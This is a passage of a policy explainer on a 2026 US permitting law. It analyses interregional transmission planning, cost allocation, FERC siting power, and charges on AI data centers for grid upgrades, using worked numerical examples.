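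The law also bans federal rights of first refusal for interregional lines. Such a right gives the local utility the first chance to build a line in its territory, so other companies cannot bid. Supporters expect bidding to lower costs. Utilities usually answer that bidding takes time and that they know their own systems best. Several states have their own first-refusal laws, which the ban may leave in force.

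A joint planning requirement does not oblige anyone to build, so two regions can study a line together and still decide against it. By contrast, the Big Wires Act, an older proposal on ACEG's list, would have set a minimum of 30 percent for the power that neighboring regions can exchange.

### Who pays, and for which benefits

BAAJA sets federal standards for measuring a power line's benefits and dividing its costs, which regions have done using different methods. Rep. Josh Harder, a California Democrat, called the cost-sharing rules "by far probably the most important part of this bill" (DiGangi, 2026, *BAAJA gives federal regulators ‘bigger hammer’ to break transmission blocks*).

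The choice of benefits can decide whether a line makes sense at all. Suppose a $3 billion line runs from a windy western state, through a middle state, to an eastern state with many data centers. The planners estimate these benefits over the life of the line:

| | Western state | Middle state | Eastern state | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheaper power | $0.3 billion | $0.3 billion | $1.8 billion | $2.4 billion |
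| Fewer outages and other savings | $0.3 billion | $0.5 billion | $0.8 billion | $1.6 billion |
| Share of the cost, if both count | $0.45 billion | $0.60 billion | $1.95 billion | $3.0 billion |

The line is worth $4 billion if the planners count all its benefits, but less than it costs if they count only cheaper power, in which case nobody builds it. Counting all the benefits makes the middle state's share of the cost 20 percent, or $600 million. The state would pay 12.5 percent, or $375 million, if the planners built the line anyway and divided the cost based on the benefits of cheaper power alone. Its officials therefore have a reason to argue that the outage savings are exaggerated, even though the state comes out ahead in both cases.

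Order 1920 requires planners to measure seven benefits, including cheaper generation, fewer shortages, protection in extreme weather and the savings from not having to replace an old line. For lines between regions, the failed 2024 permitting bill would have required FERC to ensure that cost-sharing plans considered a minimum list of reliability and affordability benefits, according to Grid Strategies' *EPRA Transmission Explainer*. A common list stops a region from rejecting a line by ignoring most of its benefits. Disputes will continue, though, because planners still have to put a dollar value on blackouts that may never happen.

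These rules divide costs among regions and their customers. BAAJA deals separately with what a data center should pay when its own demand makes an upgrade necessary.

### More power on existing routes

Replacing the wires on existing towers is often the fastest way to add transmission capacity. A traditional line has a steel core that expands as it heats up, so the line sags toward trees or the ground if it carries too much current. Newer wires with a composite core sag much less and can carry up to about twice the current.

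The developer needs little or no new land because the route already exists. The NEPA exclusion for this work also removes much of the federal review. St. John cited a 2024 study by the University of California, Berkeley, and the think tank GridLab, which found that widespread use of advanced wires could quadruple the pace at which the grid adds capacity by 2035.

As introduced, the bill also required investor-owned utilities to use advanced technology, including the best available wires, on all new lines, and to upgrade existing lines where the benefits outweighed the costs, according to Pomerantz and Tait. Utilities can earn more from an expensive new line than from a cheap improvement to an old one, so they might not choose the improvement unless a regulator requires it.

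Upgrading the wires on existing lines cannot replace every new line. It helps most on lines of up to about 50 miles, where heat usually limits how much power the line can carry. On much longer lines, voltage problems tend to limit the flow before the wires get too hot. Upgrades also cannot connect a wind farm to a city if there is no line between them.

### One line across three states

The $3 billion line in the example would first appear in a joint plan by the two regions it connects. State officials can take part in the planning and argue that batteries, local power plants or better wires would be cheaper. They can also object at FERC to how the costs are divided. If they lose, the state commission generally has to let its utilities collect the state's share from customers, because FERC's decision on transmission costs overrides the state's.

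The regions then choose a developer, which picks a detailed route and applies to all three states. The western and eastern states approve the line within a year. The middle state's commission hears from farmers and rejects it.

Before BAAJA, the project would probably have ended there, or the developer would have spent years redesigning it. Now the developer can ask FERC for a permit. FERC has to study the line's environmental effects, and a full impact statement can take up to two years. The middle state can submit evidence and ask for a different route, and FERC can attach conditions to the permit.

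FERC's approval replaces the state's approval of the line, but the developer may still need other permits, such as a wetland permit and a right-of-way over federal land. The state may still review some effects on water quality, within BAAJA's tighter limits. Counties can usually regulate practical matters such as heavy trucks on their roads, as long as they do not use those rules to block the project.

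The state can also sue in a federal appeals court, after first asking FERC to reconsider. BAAJA's limits on remedies make an environmental argument less useful, because the permit would stay in force while FERC fixed its environmental study. The state would do better to argue that FERC misused its power under the Federal Power Act, because a court that agreed could still cancel the permit.

If the states take one year, FERC takes two, and planning, land purchases and construction take another five, the line opens after about eight years. By this rough estimate, the new authority shortens the process but still leaves it long. The Department of Energy's *Transmission Siting and Permitting Efforts* says that large lines typically need action by many federal, state, local and tribal authorities. A delay at any of them can hold up construction.

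BAAJA weakens a state's veto, but the threat of delay still gives the state something to bargain with. The middle state's best opportunity to bargain comes before it refuses the line. It can approve the line on the condition that the developer moves the route away from homes or builds a connection that delivers power to local customers. The developer may accept to avoid two years at FERC. Grain Belt's developer greatly increased the amount of power it planned to deliver in Missouri after the state had approved the line.

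### The case for transmission as the main gain

Even groups that fought the bill liked its transmission section. Heatmap News' *Why Everyone Loves BAAJA's Transmission Section* (2026) quoted John Podesta, a former climate adviser to Biden, who called the changes "pretty good" before criticizing other parts of the bill. Holly Bender of the Sierra Club listed them among "policies we've championed before."

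Long lines let a region import power when its own plants fail or power is cheaper elsewhere. During the winter storm of February 2021, grid operators in the central United States imported large amounts of power from the east. Texas, which had few connections to its neighbors, cut power to millions of customers. *Transmission expansion could spur billions in savings, especially in PJM* (Howland, 2026) describes a study that found about a dozen projects in the eastern grid could lower retail electricity prices and improve reliability while helping to meet rising demand. PJM, the grid operator for all or part of 13 states, serves northern Virginia, which has the world's largest cluster of data centers.

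Wind and solar developers gain the most because they have to build where the wind and sun are strong, while gas plants can often go closer to their customers. But a line can carry power from any source. Manish Bapna, NRDC's president, warned that the country's affordability and climate crises would get worse if the new lines carried electricity from fossil fuels instead of clean energy.

Heinrich introduced the bill to the public with the story of the SunZia power line. SunZia is a good example of slow permitting but a weaker argument for FERC's new power, because federal agencies caused much of the delay and FERC could have helped only with New Mexico's rejection in 2018. The new deadlines for environmental reviews may matter more for a line like SunZia that crosses a lot of federal land.

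NRDC also argued that other studies overstated BAAJA's benefits by assuming that regional planning under Order 1920 would bring none without the new law. This criticism is fair, because the order was already in force, but it applies less to lines between regions, where the old rules had produced almost nothing. The title's clearest additions are therefore the joint plans and FERC's stronger approval power.

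They will not help everywhere. Texas is one of the busiest places for data center construction, but its power lines will still depend mostly on state decisions. The old backstop excluded the main Texas grid, and FERC has little authority there.

### Objections from states, landowners and utilities

State officials object to losing control and to paying for other states' choices. As a FERC commissioner, Mark Christie, a former Virginia regulator, voted against Order 1920 because he thought it would make customers pay for lines that served other states' clean energy policies. Some Republicans proposed a stronger safeguard, the FAIR Act, which would bar developers from charging customers in a state for certain lines unless that state's officials had expressly consented, according to ACEG.

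That rule would protect a state from paying for a line it does not need. It would also let a state refuse to pay and still get cheaper power and fewer outages, because electricity flows through the whole connected grid. If several states did this, the remaining customers might not be able to afford the line. BAAJA avoids this by tying payment to benefits, but it requires states to trust estimates they may have good reason to doubt.

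Landowners object that FERC's five members are presidential appointees in Washington, while a state commissioner may have to answer to local voters. An owner who expects to lose also has less reason to hold out for a better price. Fair payment covers the market value of the easement and any loss in the value of the remaining land, but not a family's attachment to a farm. The strongest reply is that one owner could otherwise stop a line that would help millions of people. The same reasoning has long applied to highways and pipelines, but it will not satisfy an owner whose state agreed that the line should go elsewhere.

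Some utilities may oppose the law even though they earn a return on what they build, because a new line can bring in cheap power that competes with their own plants. Pomerantz and Tait cited an estimate by the economist Catherine Hausman that better grid connections would have cut the net revenue of two subsidiaries of Entergy, a southern utility company, by $850 million in 2022. They expected the most opposition from utilities in the Southeast, which mostly plan their own grids.

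Many utilities prefer to build local lines, which get less scrutiny and do not threaten their power plants. Some of this work is necessary because old equipment wears out. To discourage unnecessary local projects, the bill as introduced let state regulators refer a utility's local plans to a joint team of state and FERC investigators. If the utility had passed over more cost-effective projects or obstructed regional planning, FERC could cut its profit rate on the local lines and fine it up to $5 million per project.

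The fine is modest. If a utility puts $50 million of shareholders' money into a $100 million local line and earns a 10 percent return on that money, it makes about $5 million in the first year. The cut in the profit rate could cost the utility more, because the loss would last for decades. Both penalties apply only if a state asks for an investigation, and many state commissions have close ties to the utilities they regulate.

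## Who pays for the grid that data centers need?

A utility that strengthens its grid for a data center usually recovers much of the cost from all its customers. Section 2107 of BAAJA changes this for transmission by directing FERC to make large data centers pay for the upgrades they cause. It also offers states an optional set of further protections called the Ratepayer Protection Floor. Most descriptions of the section come from summaries of the introduced bill or from people arguing over it before it passed, and they differ on how much a data center has to pay.

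### How a data center's costs reach other customers

Each year a utility adds up what its transmission system costs, including maintenance, taxes, repayment for past construction and a profit for investors. It divides the total among its customers, usually by how much power each uses when demand is highest. The cost of new lines goes into the same total. If the total grows faster than demand, rates go up for everyone, including customers who use no more power than before.

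Developers usually pay for equipment that only they use, such as the substation at the data center and the short line leading to it. Most disputes are about network upgrades, which are changes to shared lines and transformers farther away. Kathy Castor, a Florida Democrat, told the House that a large data center could require new power plants, transmission lines and local transformers, with costs that "can be passed on to all rate payers" (Office of Rep. Castor, *Ratepayer Protection Act Remarks*, 2026).

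Averaging costs across customers makes sense when a stronger line can serve anyone, later customers will use it too, and each new customer helps pay for the old grid. For decades, demand grew through thousands of homes and shops, none of which made an upgrade necessary on its own. Averaging works less well when one customer uses as much power as a city. Data centers used about 4.4 percent of US electricity in 2023, and the Energy Department expected 6.7 to 12 percent by 2028, according to *What BAAJA bill means for data centers* (Edwards, 2026).

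The conflict is sharpest in PJM, the grid that serves northern Virginia's data centers. PJM spreads half the cost of its largest lines across the whole region, so a family in Maryland can help pay for a line that Virginia needs. Maryland's ratepayer advocate, a state official who represents utility customers, filed a complaint with FERC arguing that PJM improperly charges customers for data center projects that do not benefit them (Howland, 2026, *Maryland lawmakers back data center transmission cost complaint at FERC*).

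FERC could have acted without a new law, but it moved cautiously. Energy Secretary Wright had argued that connecting large loads to interstate transmission was "squarely within the Commission's jurisdiction." In June 2026 the commissioners unanimously declined to take over those connections from the states (Latitude Media, *One Senate Democrat's answer to Trump's Ratepayer Protection Pledge*). They acknowledged that existing rates and terms had not kept up with data centers. FERC also ordered PJM to justify its rules for large loads or change them. Advocates from five states complained that the order did not address who pays for network upgrades (Howland, 2026, *FERC fails to shield PJM consumers from data center transmission costs*).

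### An illustrative example

Suppose an existing grid costs $1,000 million a year and serves 10,000 megawatts of demand. Connecting a 1,000-megawatt data center would require upgrades that add $200 million a year.

Under averaging, the utility divides $1,200 million by 11,000 megawatts. The data center pays about $109 million, a little more than half of what its upgrades cost. The other customers pay about $1,091 million, or $91 million more than before, although their demand has not changed.

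If the data center instead pays the full $200 million, the other customers still pay $1,000 million, the same as before it arrived.

Averaging can also lower other customers' bills. If the upgrades cost $100 million a year, other customers' total annual bill would stay the same. If the upgrades cost $50 million, that bill would fall by about $45 million, because the data center would be paying for part of the old grid. So a data center can lower everyone's rates if it connects where the grid has spare capacity, but it can raise them a lot if it needs a long new line.

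### What the law charges

According to Heinrich's September fact sheet from the U.S. Senate Committee on Energy and Natural Resources, data centers would have to pay "all of their associated transmission costs, rather than relying on a voluntary structure." Voluntary payment had been the usual approach in Washington. The Trump administration had asked technology companies to sign a Ratepayer Protection Pledge. An earlier Senate proposal, described in the committee's *The GRID Savings Act*, let large users volunteer to fund certain transmission upgrades in return for transmission service.

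Other accounts of the introduced bill also describe a binding rule. The bill "explicitly prohibits charging non-data center customers for data center costs," according to *Estimating the US Energy System Impacts of BAAJA* (King, Bower and colleagues, 2026), a study by the research firm Rhodium Group. *Grid Funding from Data Centers in BAAJA* (Goggin, Zimmerman and colleagues, 2026), a white paper from Grid Strategies, says utilities would have to charge data centers more for transmission and use the extra money to reduce what other customers pay.

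These descriptions fit at least two formulas. A data center might pay only for its upgrades, or it might pay for its upgrades and also a share of the existing grid. Evergreen Action's *BAAJA Is a Clean Energy Affordability Bill* (2026), by a climate group that supported the bill, describes it both ways. In one place data centers pay "the costs they incur," and in another they pay "more than the costs they incur." The difference is large in the example:

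| Charge | Data center pays | Other customers pay | Change for other customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging, the usual practice | $109 million | $1,091 million | $91 million more |
| Upgrades only | $200 million | $1,000 million | None |
| Upgrades plus a share of the existing grid | $291 million | $909 million | $91 million less |

In the last row, the data center pays $200 million for its upgrades and one-eleventh of the $1,000 million for the existing grid, because it accounts for one-eleventh of demand.

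Evergreen Action's promise of extra money for "lowering everyone else's bills" fits the last row best. That formula would be a bigger break with FERC's past policy. Since the 1990s, FERC has generally let utilities charge a transmission customer either the average cost of the grid or the cost of its upgrades, whichever is higher, but not both. Goggin and colleagues called the bill "a major shift in the current paradigm for transmission pricing policies," which suggests that it does more than apply that policy. Heinrich's phrase about "associated" costs could describe either formula. If the law requires data centers to pay only the upgrade cost, they will lower other people's bills only in comparison with the increase that averaging would have caused.

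State commissions probably still have some control over where the money goes, because they set retail prices and a data center is usually a retail customer. Edwards, citing a November fact sheet from Heinrich, wrote that states "could use the revenue to reduce rates for existing customers." This fits most simply with Grid Strategies' account if FERC's rule lowers the transmission costs that a utility recovers from its other customers, and the state divides the savings among homes, shops and factories. A state could give most of the savings to its factories and little to households.

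### Which data centers pay

Edwards described the charge as applying to "large data centers." The threshold matters mainly for smaller sites, because a 500-megawatt AI data center would exceed any that regulators have seriously considered. Wright's 2025 request to FERC used 20 megawatts, Ohio regulators used 25 for one utility's data center rules, and a 2025 Texas law used 75. If the threshold is high, a developer might also split one project into several smaller ones, each with its own meter, to stay below it.

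Whether a data center pays the new charge may depend more on its location than its size. FERC has little power over transmission rates in most of Texas, or over the rates of city-owned and federal utilities. Colossus 2, the largest operating AI data center, is in the territory of the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal utility. It may not have to pay the charge unless BAAJA extends FERC's powers to such utilities.

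Congress may also exempt some data centers before FERC writes any rules. On December 3, the day Trump signed BAAJA, the Senate passed S. 5848 by unanimous consent at the request of Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat. The bill would exempt data centers used mainly for communications, such as internet, cable or phone service. *Congress Is Fast-Tracking A New BAAJA Data-Center Loophole* (Johnson, 2026), a post on a climate blog that opposed BAAJA, cites a Bloomberg report on the exemption. The bill's managers had planned it as a last technical amendment to BAAJA. The House is likely to vote on the bill on December 8 under a fast procedure that requires a two-thirds majority.

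A law about AI should arguably exempt a phone company's switching center, which uses far less power than an AI data center, but the exemption's wording is a problem. Johnson quoted Earthjustice's warning, from its analysis of the amendment, that an exclusion for facilities used mainly for "information services" could cover cloud computing and AI services such as ChatGPT and Claude.

The warning is plausible. Communications law has long defined an information service broadly enough to include storing, processing and retrieving information over a network, which is much of what a cloud data center does. If S. 5848 uses that definition, a company could argue that a data center running AI models for users qualifies. A court might instead read the phrase narrowly because it appears in a list with internet access and internet phone calls. The argument for an exemption would be weaker for a data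 center that only trains models, since it serves no outside users. Earthjustice called the effect uncertain, and Congress could settle the question by adding a sentence that excludes AI and cloud computing from the exemption.

The draft letter *House Oppose Exemptions to Data Center Ratepayer Protections* (2026) urges House leaders to oppose the change and objects that the Senate passed it "with no debate and no vote." The letter cites the bill as S. 5854, while Johnson links to S. 5848.

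### The Ratepayer Protection Floor

States do not appear to have to adopt the Floor, though its name suggests a minimum that every state must meet. Goggin and colleagues described it as additional policies that "could be implemented by states," and *BAAJA, data centers, and (un)affordability* (Kircher and Cha, 2026) says the state part of section 2107 consists mostly of voluntary steps. Evergreen Action, however, wrote that the bill would "establish minimum safeguards for ratepayers."

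Congress had constitutional reasons to make it optional. The Supreme Court has held that Congress cannot order a state to carry out a federal regulatory program. But in 1982 the court upheld a law that required state utility commissions to consider certain federal standards, because the commissions could still reject them. E&E News' *Lawmakers, companies tread carefully on data center energy bill* describes the same approach in the Ratepayer Protection Act, a separate bill that Castor led with Republican Rep. Gabe Evans of Colorado. Congress could have gone further by taking over part of the regulation, but few members wanted FERC to set household electricity prices.

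Supporters describe several protections beyond the transmission charge. The most useful to households would keep them from paying for upgrades if a data center closes early or never opens. Evergreen Action said the bill would provide this protection and go beyond what many states do now. A state can protect households this way by requiring a developer to put up money in advance, pay a minimum bill whether or not it uses the power, and pay a fee if it leaves early.

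Utilities will also have to report their electricity sales to data centers separately, according to Edwards. A state commission cannot tell whether data centers pay enough if the utility groups them with steel mills and shopping centers. Another section provides federal technical help for communities considering a data center. A county with a small planning office could use this help to check a developer's claims about power demand before voting on a project.

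Some states may need little encouragement. When the House passed the Ratepayer Protection Act in September 2026, the research firm ClearView Energy Partners said the bill would "largely reinforce" states' existing shift toward special rates for large loads (Howland, 2026, *House passes ratepayer protection bill to limit data center cost shifts*). The Floor will probably also reinforce that shift. It will be useful to states already concerned about data center costs, but states that compete for data centers with cheap power can ignore it.

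### Data centers with their own power

Supporters and critics describe rules about paying for the grid. Wright went further, claiming that developers must supply their own power. But a developer can still buy power from a utility, and Kircher and Cha wrote that nothing in BAAJA would stop a developer from leaving the grid and running gas turbines instead.

Vincent (2026) told the industry in *5 Things You Didn't Know About BAAJA and Data Centers* that the Senate-passed bill could change behind-the-meter strategies. The transmission charge will probably affect the main types of self-supply differently.

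A data center with no grid connection uses no transmission service, so it has none to pay for. If the developer instead contracts with a new solar farm or reactor 100 miles away, the power travels over the grid. The new plant adds to the electricity supply, but the data center still needs transmission and should have to pay for it.

Dividing the cost is hardest when a data center has its own plant but wants the grid for backup. Suppose the 1,000-megawatt data center in the example builds 800 megawatts of gas turbines and normally takes only 200 megawatts from the grid. If it wants the utility to supply all 1,000 when the turbines fail, the grid may still need the full $200 million a year in upgrades. Under averaging, the data center would pay about $24 million a year if it were billed for only the 200 megawatts it normally takes. The other customers would then pay about $176 million a year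 more than before, almost twice the increase they would face if the data center had no turbines.

A charge for the full cost of the upgrades avoids this problem, because the amount depends on what the utility had to build. It also gives the developer a reason to need less grid capacity. If the data center agrees never to take more than 200 megawatts, even when its turbines fail, the utility can build a smaller connection. In December 2025, FERC told PJM to offer new kinds of service to customers located beside power plants, including one with a fixed limit on how much they can take from the grid.

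Kircher and Cha worried that the new charge could push more developers off the grid and toward inefficient, polluting turbines. The charge alone seems too small to do that often. In the example, the data center pays $91 million a year more when it covers all its upgrades than it does under averaging. An AI data center of that size costs tens of billions of dollars, so its owner would usually pay much more than $91 million to open a year earlier.

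Evergreen Action reported that developers had proposed about 90 gigawatts of on-site gas plants before BAAJA, mainly because they could not get grid power soon enough. Evergreen expects new transmission lines to reduce that demand for turbines. They may eventually do so, but a line that takes eight years to build will not help a company that wants power in 2028. In the meantime, having to pay more for the grid as well as wait for it gives developers another reason to choose turbines.

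### Where the $55 billion comes from

Goggin and colleagues estimated that changes to federal transmission pricing under the bill as introduced could bring in $55 billion from data centers, $35 billion more than they might otherwise pay. Heinrich's office used the estimate to promote the bill and said the figures covered the next decade, according to Edwards.

Arnold Ventures, the philanthropy of John and Laura Arnold, supported the white paper. Gretchen Kershaw, who co-wrote it, had praised BAAJA's transmission title. The estimate came from people who favored the policy, though that doesn't make it wrong.

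The $35 billion estimate is the difference between forecasts of what data centers would pay for transmission with and without the bill. Both forecasts depend on how many data centers companies build, where they build them and how much the necessary upgrades cost. If only half the expected demand appears, the charge would probably collect about half as much. If more states than expected would have made data centers pay anyway, BAAJA would add less than $35 billion to what they pay.

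The extra payments would average $3.5 billion a year, about 0.7 percent of the more than $500 billion that American electricity customers pay annually. Spread evenly, that is roughly a dollar on a monthly bill of $150. The benefit would be larger in places such as northern Virginia and close to nothing where no one is building data centers.

The $35 billion is also a transfer, because the lines and substations cost the same whoever pays for them. BAAJA could save money overall if the charge leads a developer to pick a location with spare capacity or to use less power when demand is highest. Those savings would be in addition to the transfer and are harder to predict.

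### The case that households will notice little

On November 12, a week before the Senate passed the bill, J. Mijin Cha of the University of California, Santa Cruz, and Kevin Kircher of Purdue University sent congressional staff a memo titled *BAAJA Data Center Provisions Have Few Affordability Benefits* (2026). They warned of faster data center construction "with little or no affordability benefit," and published the same argument on Kircher's website that day.

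Grid Strategies estimated how much data centers would pay for transmission, while Cha and Kircher asked how much protection households would get on their whole bill. They did not need to dispute the $55 billion to make their argument. Both can be right, because $35 billion is a lot of money for transmission but very little compared with what Americans will spend on electricity over ten years.

#### Generation costs

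According to Kircher and Cha, section 2107 gives FERC clear procedures and deadlines only for transmission costs, which make up about 15 percent of retail electricity bills, and leaves the other 85 percent mainly to the states. Most of that 85 percent pays for power plants and local distribution lines.

Heinrich's November fact sheet seemed to go further. According to Edwards's summary of it, large data centers would have to pay for their electricity as well as for grid upgrades. But data centers already pay for the electricity they use. The concern is that their demand raises the price for everyone else, and requiring them to pay their own electricity costs does not necessarily prevent this.

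PJM pays power plants to be available when demand is highest, and it sets the price in an auction. The price for the year beginning in June 2025 was about nine times the previous year's, and PJM's independent market monitor attributed most of the total cost to data centers, including ones not yet built. Every customer's utility paid the higher price. In states where utilities own their plants, the cost reaches customers more slowly, as the utility builds a new plant and adds its cost to everyone's rates.

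Even a small increase in the price of power can cancel the savings on transmission. If the 10,000 megawatts of existing demand in the example is a peak, and average use is 55 percent of it, those customers use about 48 million megawatt-hours a year. If the data center raises the price of power by $2 per megawatt-hour, or a fifth of a cent per kilowatt-hour, they pay about $96 million more, which exceeds the $91 million they save when the data center pays for its own upgrades.

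Cha and Kircher are right about this gap, though 15 percent somewhat understates what the law could do. Transmission has been one of the faster-growing parts of electricity bills, and new lines can lower the price of power by connecting cheaper plants. Regulators can also address generation costs separately. *DOE presses PJM on ratepayer protections from large load costs* (Howland, 2026) describes a rare filing at FERC in October 2026, in which the Energy Department argued that tracking large projects could "help assign costs for new generation to the customers responsible for those investments."

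Kircher and Cha also noted that section 2107 covers only electricity. A gas utility that extends a pipeline to a data center can still spread the cost over its other customers, and heavy demand for gas can raise the price of heating a home. The 90 gigawatts of proposed turbines would burn more than a tenth of current US gas production if companies built all of them and ran them most of the time. Companies will not build all of them, but those they do build can still add to other customers' gas bills, and BAAJA's ratepayer protections do not address that cost.

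#### Optional state rules

Kircher and Cha wrote that BAAJA's protections are "only as strong as the state commissions that regulate monopoly utilities." They argued that utilities have too much influence over many commissions and earn more when they can add the cost of new construction to everyone's rates.

A utility earns a return on a new substation whether a data center or a household pays for it, and it may offer a developer generous terms to win the business. The utility commission is supposed to prevent this, but it often has to rely on the utility's own cost figures and may never see the details of a confidential contract.

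The history of large-load rates is more encouraging. Ohio adopted strict rules in 2025 over the objections of technology companies, at the request of AEP Ohio, the utility that would have to build the new lines. Utilities have reason to want protection too, because regulators may not let them recover the cost of a line that nobody uses. Voters are also paying attention. But because the Floor is optional, the households that need it most, those with the weakest commissions, are the least likely to get it.

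The federal transmission charge applies whether or not states volunteer, at least where FERC has authority. This is probably BAAJA's most valuable protection, because a state acting alone can do little about lines in other states. Maryland, for example, can set strict terms for its own data centers but cannot make one in Virginia pay for a regional line.

#### Demand that never arrives

Developers often ask several utilities for power before choosing one site, so the same data center can appear in several forecasts. A utility that builds for every request will build too much. After the strict Ohio rules took effect, requests for data center connections at AEP Ohio fell from about 30,000 megawatts to 13,000. Some developers may have gone elsewhere, but many of the dropped requests were probably never serious.

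Charging a data center for the full cost of its upgrades works only if the data center is there to pay. Suppose the utility in the example builds for 1,000 megawatts, but the data center opens at 400 and pays for upgrades in proportion to what it uses. It would pay $80 million a year, leaving $120 million for everyone else. If the company cancels the project after construction, the other customers could owe the full $200 million, which is more than they would have paid under averaging if the data center had opened.

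The Ohio rules deal with this by making new data centers pay for at least 85 percent of the capacity they reserve, for up to 12 years, even if they use less. In the example, a similar rule would collect $170 million a year from the half-empty data center. This doesn't fully protect the data center's neighbors, because a transmission line can take 40 years to pay off. If the data center closes after 12 years, they will have to pay for the remaining 28 unless another customer can use the line.

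Evergreen Action and professors Kircher and Cha disagree most directly about who pays when a data center closes or is never built. Evergreen says BAAJA keeps families from paying. Kircher and Cha say most of the state provisions do not guarantee any protection. The outcome will depend on whether FERC requires deposits and minimum payments as part of the transmission charge. If FERC bills data centers only after they begin using power, only states that require such payments themselves will protect families from failed projects.

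## Will the law speed up the building of AI data centers?

BAAJA will probably help some AI data centers open sooner, mostly by speeding up construction of the power lines and pipelines that supply them. It also eases federal review for the smaller number of data centers that need a federal permit or are planned for federal land. It does almost nothing to help projects win approval from county boards, where many data centers now run into trouble.

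Well before the bill existed, members of both parties argued in Congress that permitting legislation was needed to support the data center industry's growth, according to Mondaq's *Data centers a driving force behind bipartisan permitting reform*.

### Faster power lines

The transmission title could eventually affect more data centers than any other part of the law, because the developers of nearly all large ones want a grid connection. But Evergreen Action estimated that a clean grid would require roughly 5,000 miles of new high-voltage line a year, and said American companies built only about 300 miles in 2024. If BAAJA tripled construction to about 900 miles a year, that would still be less than a fifth of Evergreen's estimate.

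New lines also take a long time even when nothing goes wrong. A line that enters planning now and takes eight years, as in the three-state example, would open around the end of 2034. Most of the data centers it would serve have not been announced yet. Lines already partway through federal review could help sooner, since the new deadlines and limits on lawsuits may save them months or years.

Utilities can put better wires on existing towers much faster than they can build new lines, and BAAJA excludes this rewiring from NEPA. But a utility that restrings a line across private land in Ohio usually didn't need a NEPA review anyway. The exclusion should help most in the West, where lines cross federal land, and in the territory of federal utilities such as the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), which must follow NEPA when they build their own lines and plants. FERC's new rules may do little for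 Colossus 2, which is in the TVA's territory, but the NEPA changes could speed up the lines and plants that serve it.

### Faster pipelines and power plants

A developer that cannot wait for the grid usually turns to gas. Evergreen Action wrote that permitting can take up to 17 years for a power line but takes less than three for a pipeline. The 17-year figure is for the slowest lines, so the usual gap is smaller, but gas is still quicker.

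BAAJA also speeds up some work on existing pipelines by excluding it from environmental review. Johansson (2026) cautioned in *BAAJA and NEPA* that the exclusions apply only to certain pipeline activities and are not approvals. A pipeline company that wants to lay a second pipe beside its first may still need FERC's permission, and it still has to get the land and build the pipe. The exclusion saves the time FERC would have spent on the environmental study.

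The law does less for the gas plant itself. On private land, the main approval is usually a state air pollution permit, and BAAJA leaves that requirement in place. The Trump administration had already eased some federal rules on its own. In the summer of 2026, the Environmental Protection Agency exempted plants with no grid connection from certain limits on the pollutants that cause acid rain, according to the Bloomberg article *Data Center Opponents Won’t Be Thwarted by New US Permitting Law* (Liu, Thornton and Stock, 2026). BAAJA's sections on power plants matter more for nuclear, geothermal and hydropower projects, which often need a federal license or federal land. AI companies have signed contracts for all three, but new reactors are unlikely to supply much power before the 2030s.

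How much sooner a data center opens with a faster pipeline depends on what else the developer is waiting for. Suppose a company starts work on a gas-powered data center in January 2027. It needs 24 months for the building, 30 for the pipeline and 36 for the turbines. If BAAJA cuts the pipeline to 20 months, the data center still opens in January 2030, because the turbines arrive last. But if the company ordered its turbines a year before starting work, they arrive in month 24. Cutting ten months from the pipeline then lets the data center open six months sooner, in month 24 instead of month 30.

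The pipeline provisions therefore most help developers whose projects already have equipment and local approvals. These are a minority of projects, but they probably include some of the largest, because the richest companies can afford to order turbines before they know exactly where they will use them.

### Data centers that need a federal permit

The Trump administration had made federal permits for data centers themselves easier to get more than a year before BAAJA. On July 23, 2025, Trump signed Executive Order 14318, which sought to speed up data center construction, including on suitable federal land, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Data Center Energy Infrastructure*. The law firm Beveridge & Diamond's summary, *Trump Administration Issues Executive Order to Facilitate Data Center Development*, says the order told agencies to issue wetland permits faster, create new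 categorical exclusions and simplify air and water rules.

The order covers projects that add more than 100 megawatts of demand or cost at least $500 million, according to the Compute Law Blog, so it applies to nearly every large AI data center. Arnold & Porter's *Data Centers and Permitting Reform* (2025) said these projects should be able to opt in to FAST-41, the program that coordinates federal permits. The Compute Law Blog reported that in 2026 the Army Corps of Engineers issued a nationwide permit that explicitly covers filling small areas of wetland to build AI data centers.

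BAAJA makes the most difference for projects too big for these shortcuts. Suppose a data center's access road and parking lots would fill two acres of protected wetland. The nationwide permit for commercial buildings covers at most half an acre, so the developer needs an individual permit, and the Corps has to do an environmental assessment. Even if neighbors prove that assessment inadequate, a court can no longer cancel the permit under NEPA. They could have a better chance with a challenge under the Clean Water Act itself, though BAAJA limits those challenges too.

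The law also makes some of the faster treatment harder to undo. The next president can cancel an executive order on the first day in office, but only Congress can change the exclusions and lawsuit limits in BAAJA.

There is no public count of how many data centers need a federal permit. Liu and colleagues wrote that the vast majority of data centers are on private land, where state and local authorities decide whether to approve them. A developer with a choice of private sites can often avoid protected wetlands, or fill so little of them that the project qualifies for the nationwide permit.

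### Data centers on public land

BAAJA most directly affects data centers on public land, because they need federal approval. By November 2026, the Bureau of Land Management's records listed at least 17 proposed data center campuses and 13 related projects. Together they would take up over 24,000 acres, an average of about 800 acres each, in six western states, including Nevada, Utah and Oregon. The counts and total acreage come from *BAAJA backers admit permitting bill will speed data center construction* (Groetzinger, 2026), a press release from the Center for Western Priorities, a conservation group that opposed the bill.

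Most of these are only proposals, and some will never get the power or water they need. Separately, in July 2025 the Energy Department chose four of its own sites to offer for AI data centers: Idaho National Laboratory, Oak Ridge in Tennessee, Paducah in Kentucky and Savannah River in South Carolina.

Data center projects on public land benefit from the law's general provisions, including the deadlines, the narrower reviews and the protection for permits, though none of the three sections that deal mainly with data centers is about public land. The permit protection could matter to investors. In 2025 the law firm Pillsbury advised companies interested in Energy Department land that a change of administration could test their contracts and permits. It is less clear whether section 1401 protects land leases as well as permits.

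On November 18, before BAAJA passed, 115 conservation, community and faith groups asked the interior and agriculture secretaries to stop approving new commercial data centers on public land, according to Groetzinger. The groups objected that the administration was going ahead without settling whether existing law allows this kind of industrial use.

The main statute for this land, the Federal Land Policy and Management Act of 1976, lets the Interior Department permit a broad range of uses. One of its examples is leases for "small trade or manufacturing concerns," a poor description of a data center covering hundreds of acres. The government can answer that the examples don't limit what it may permit. If opponents sue, arguing that the statute doesn't authorize a data center, BAAJA's limits on NEPA cases probably would not help the developer much, because the claim would concern the government's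 power over the land and a judge could still cancel the approval.

#### The attempt to ban them

Senator Ron Wyden, an Oregon Democrat, proposed an amendment to BAAJA that would have banned data centers on public lands. The senators managing the debate left it off their list of amendments to be voted on. On the evening of November 18, Wyden and Oregon's other Democratic senator, Jeff Merkley, objected to the proposed agreement on amendment votes.

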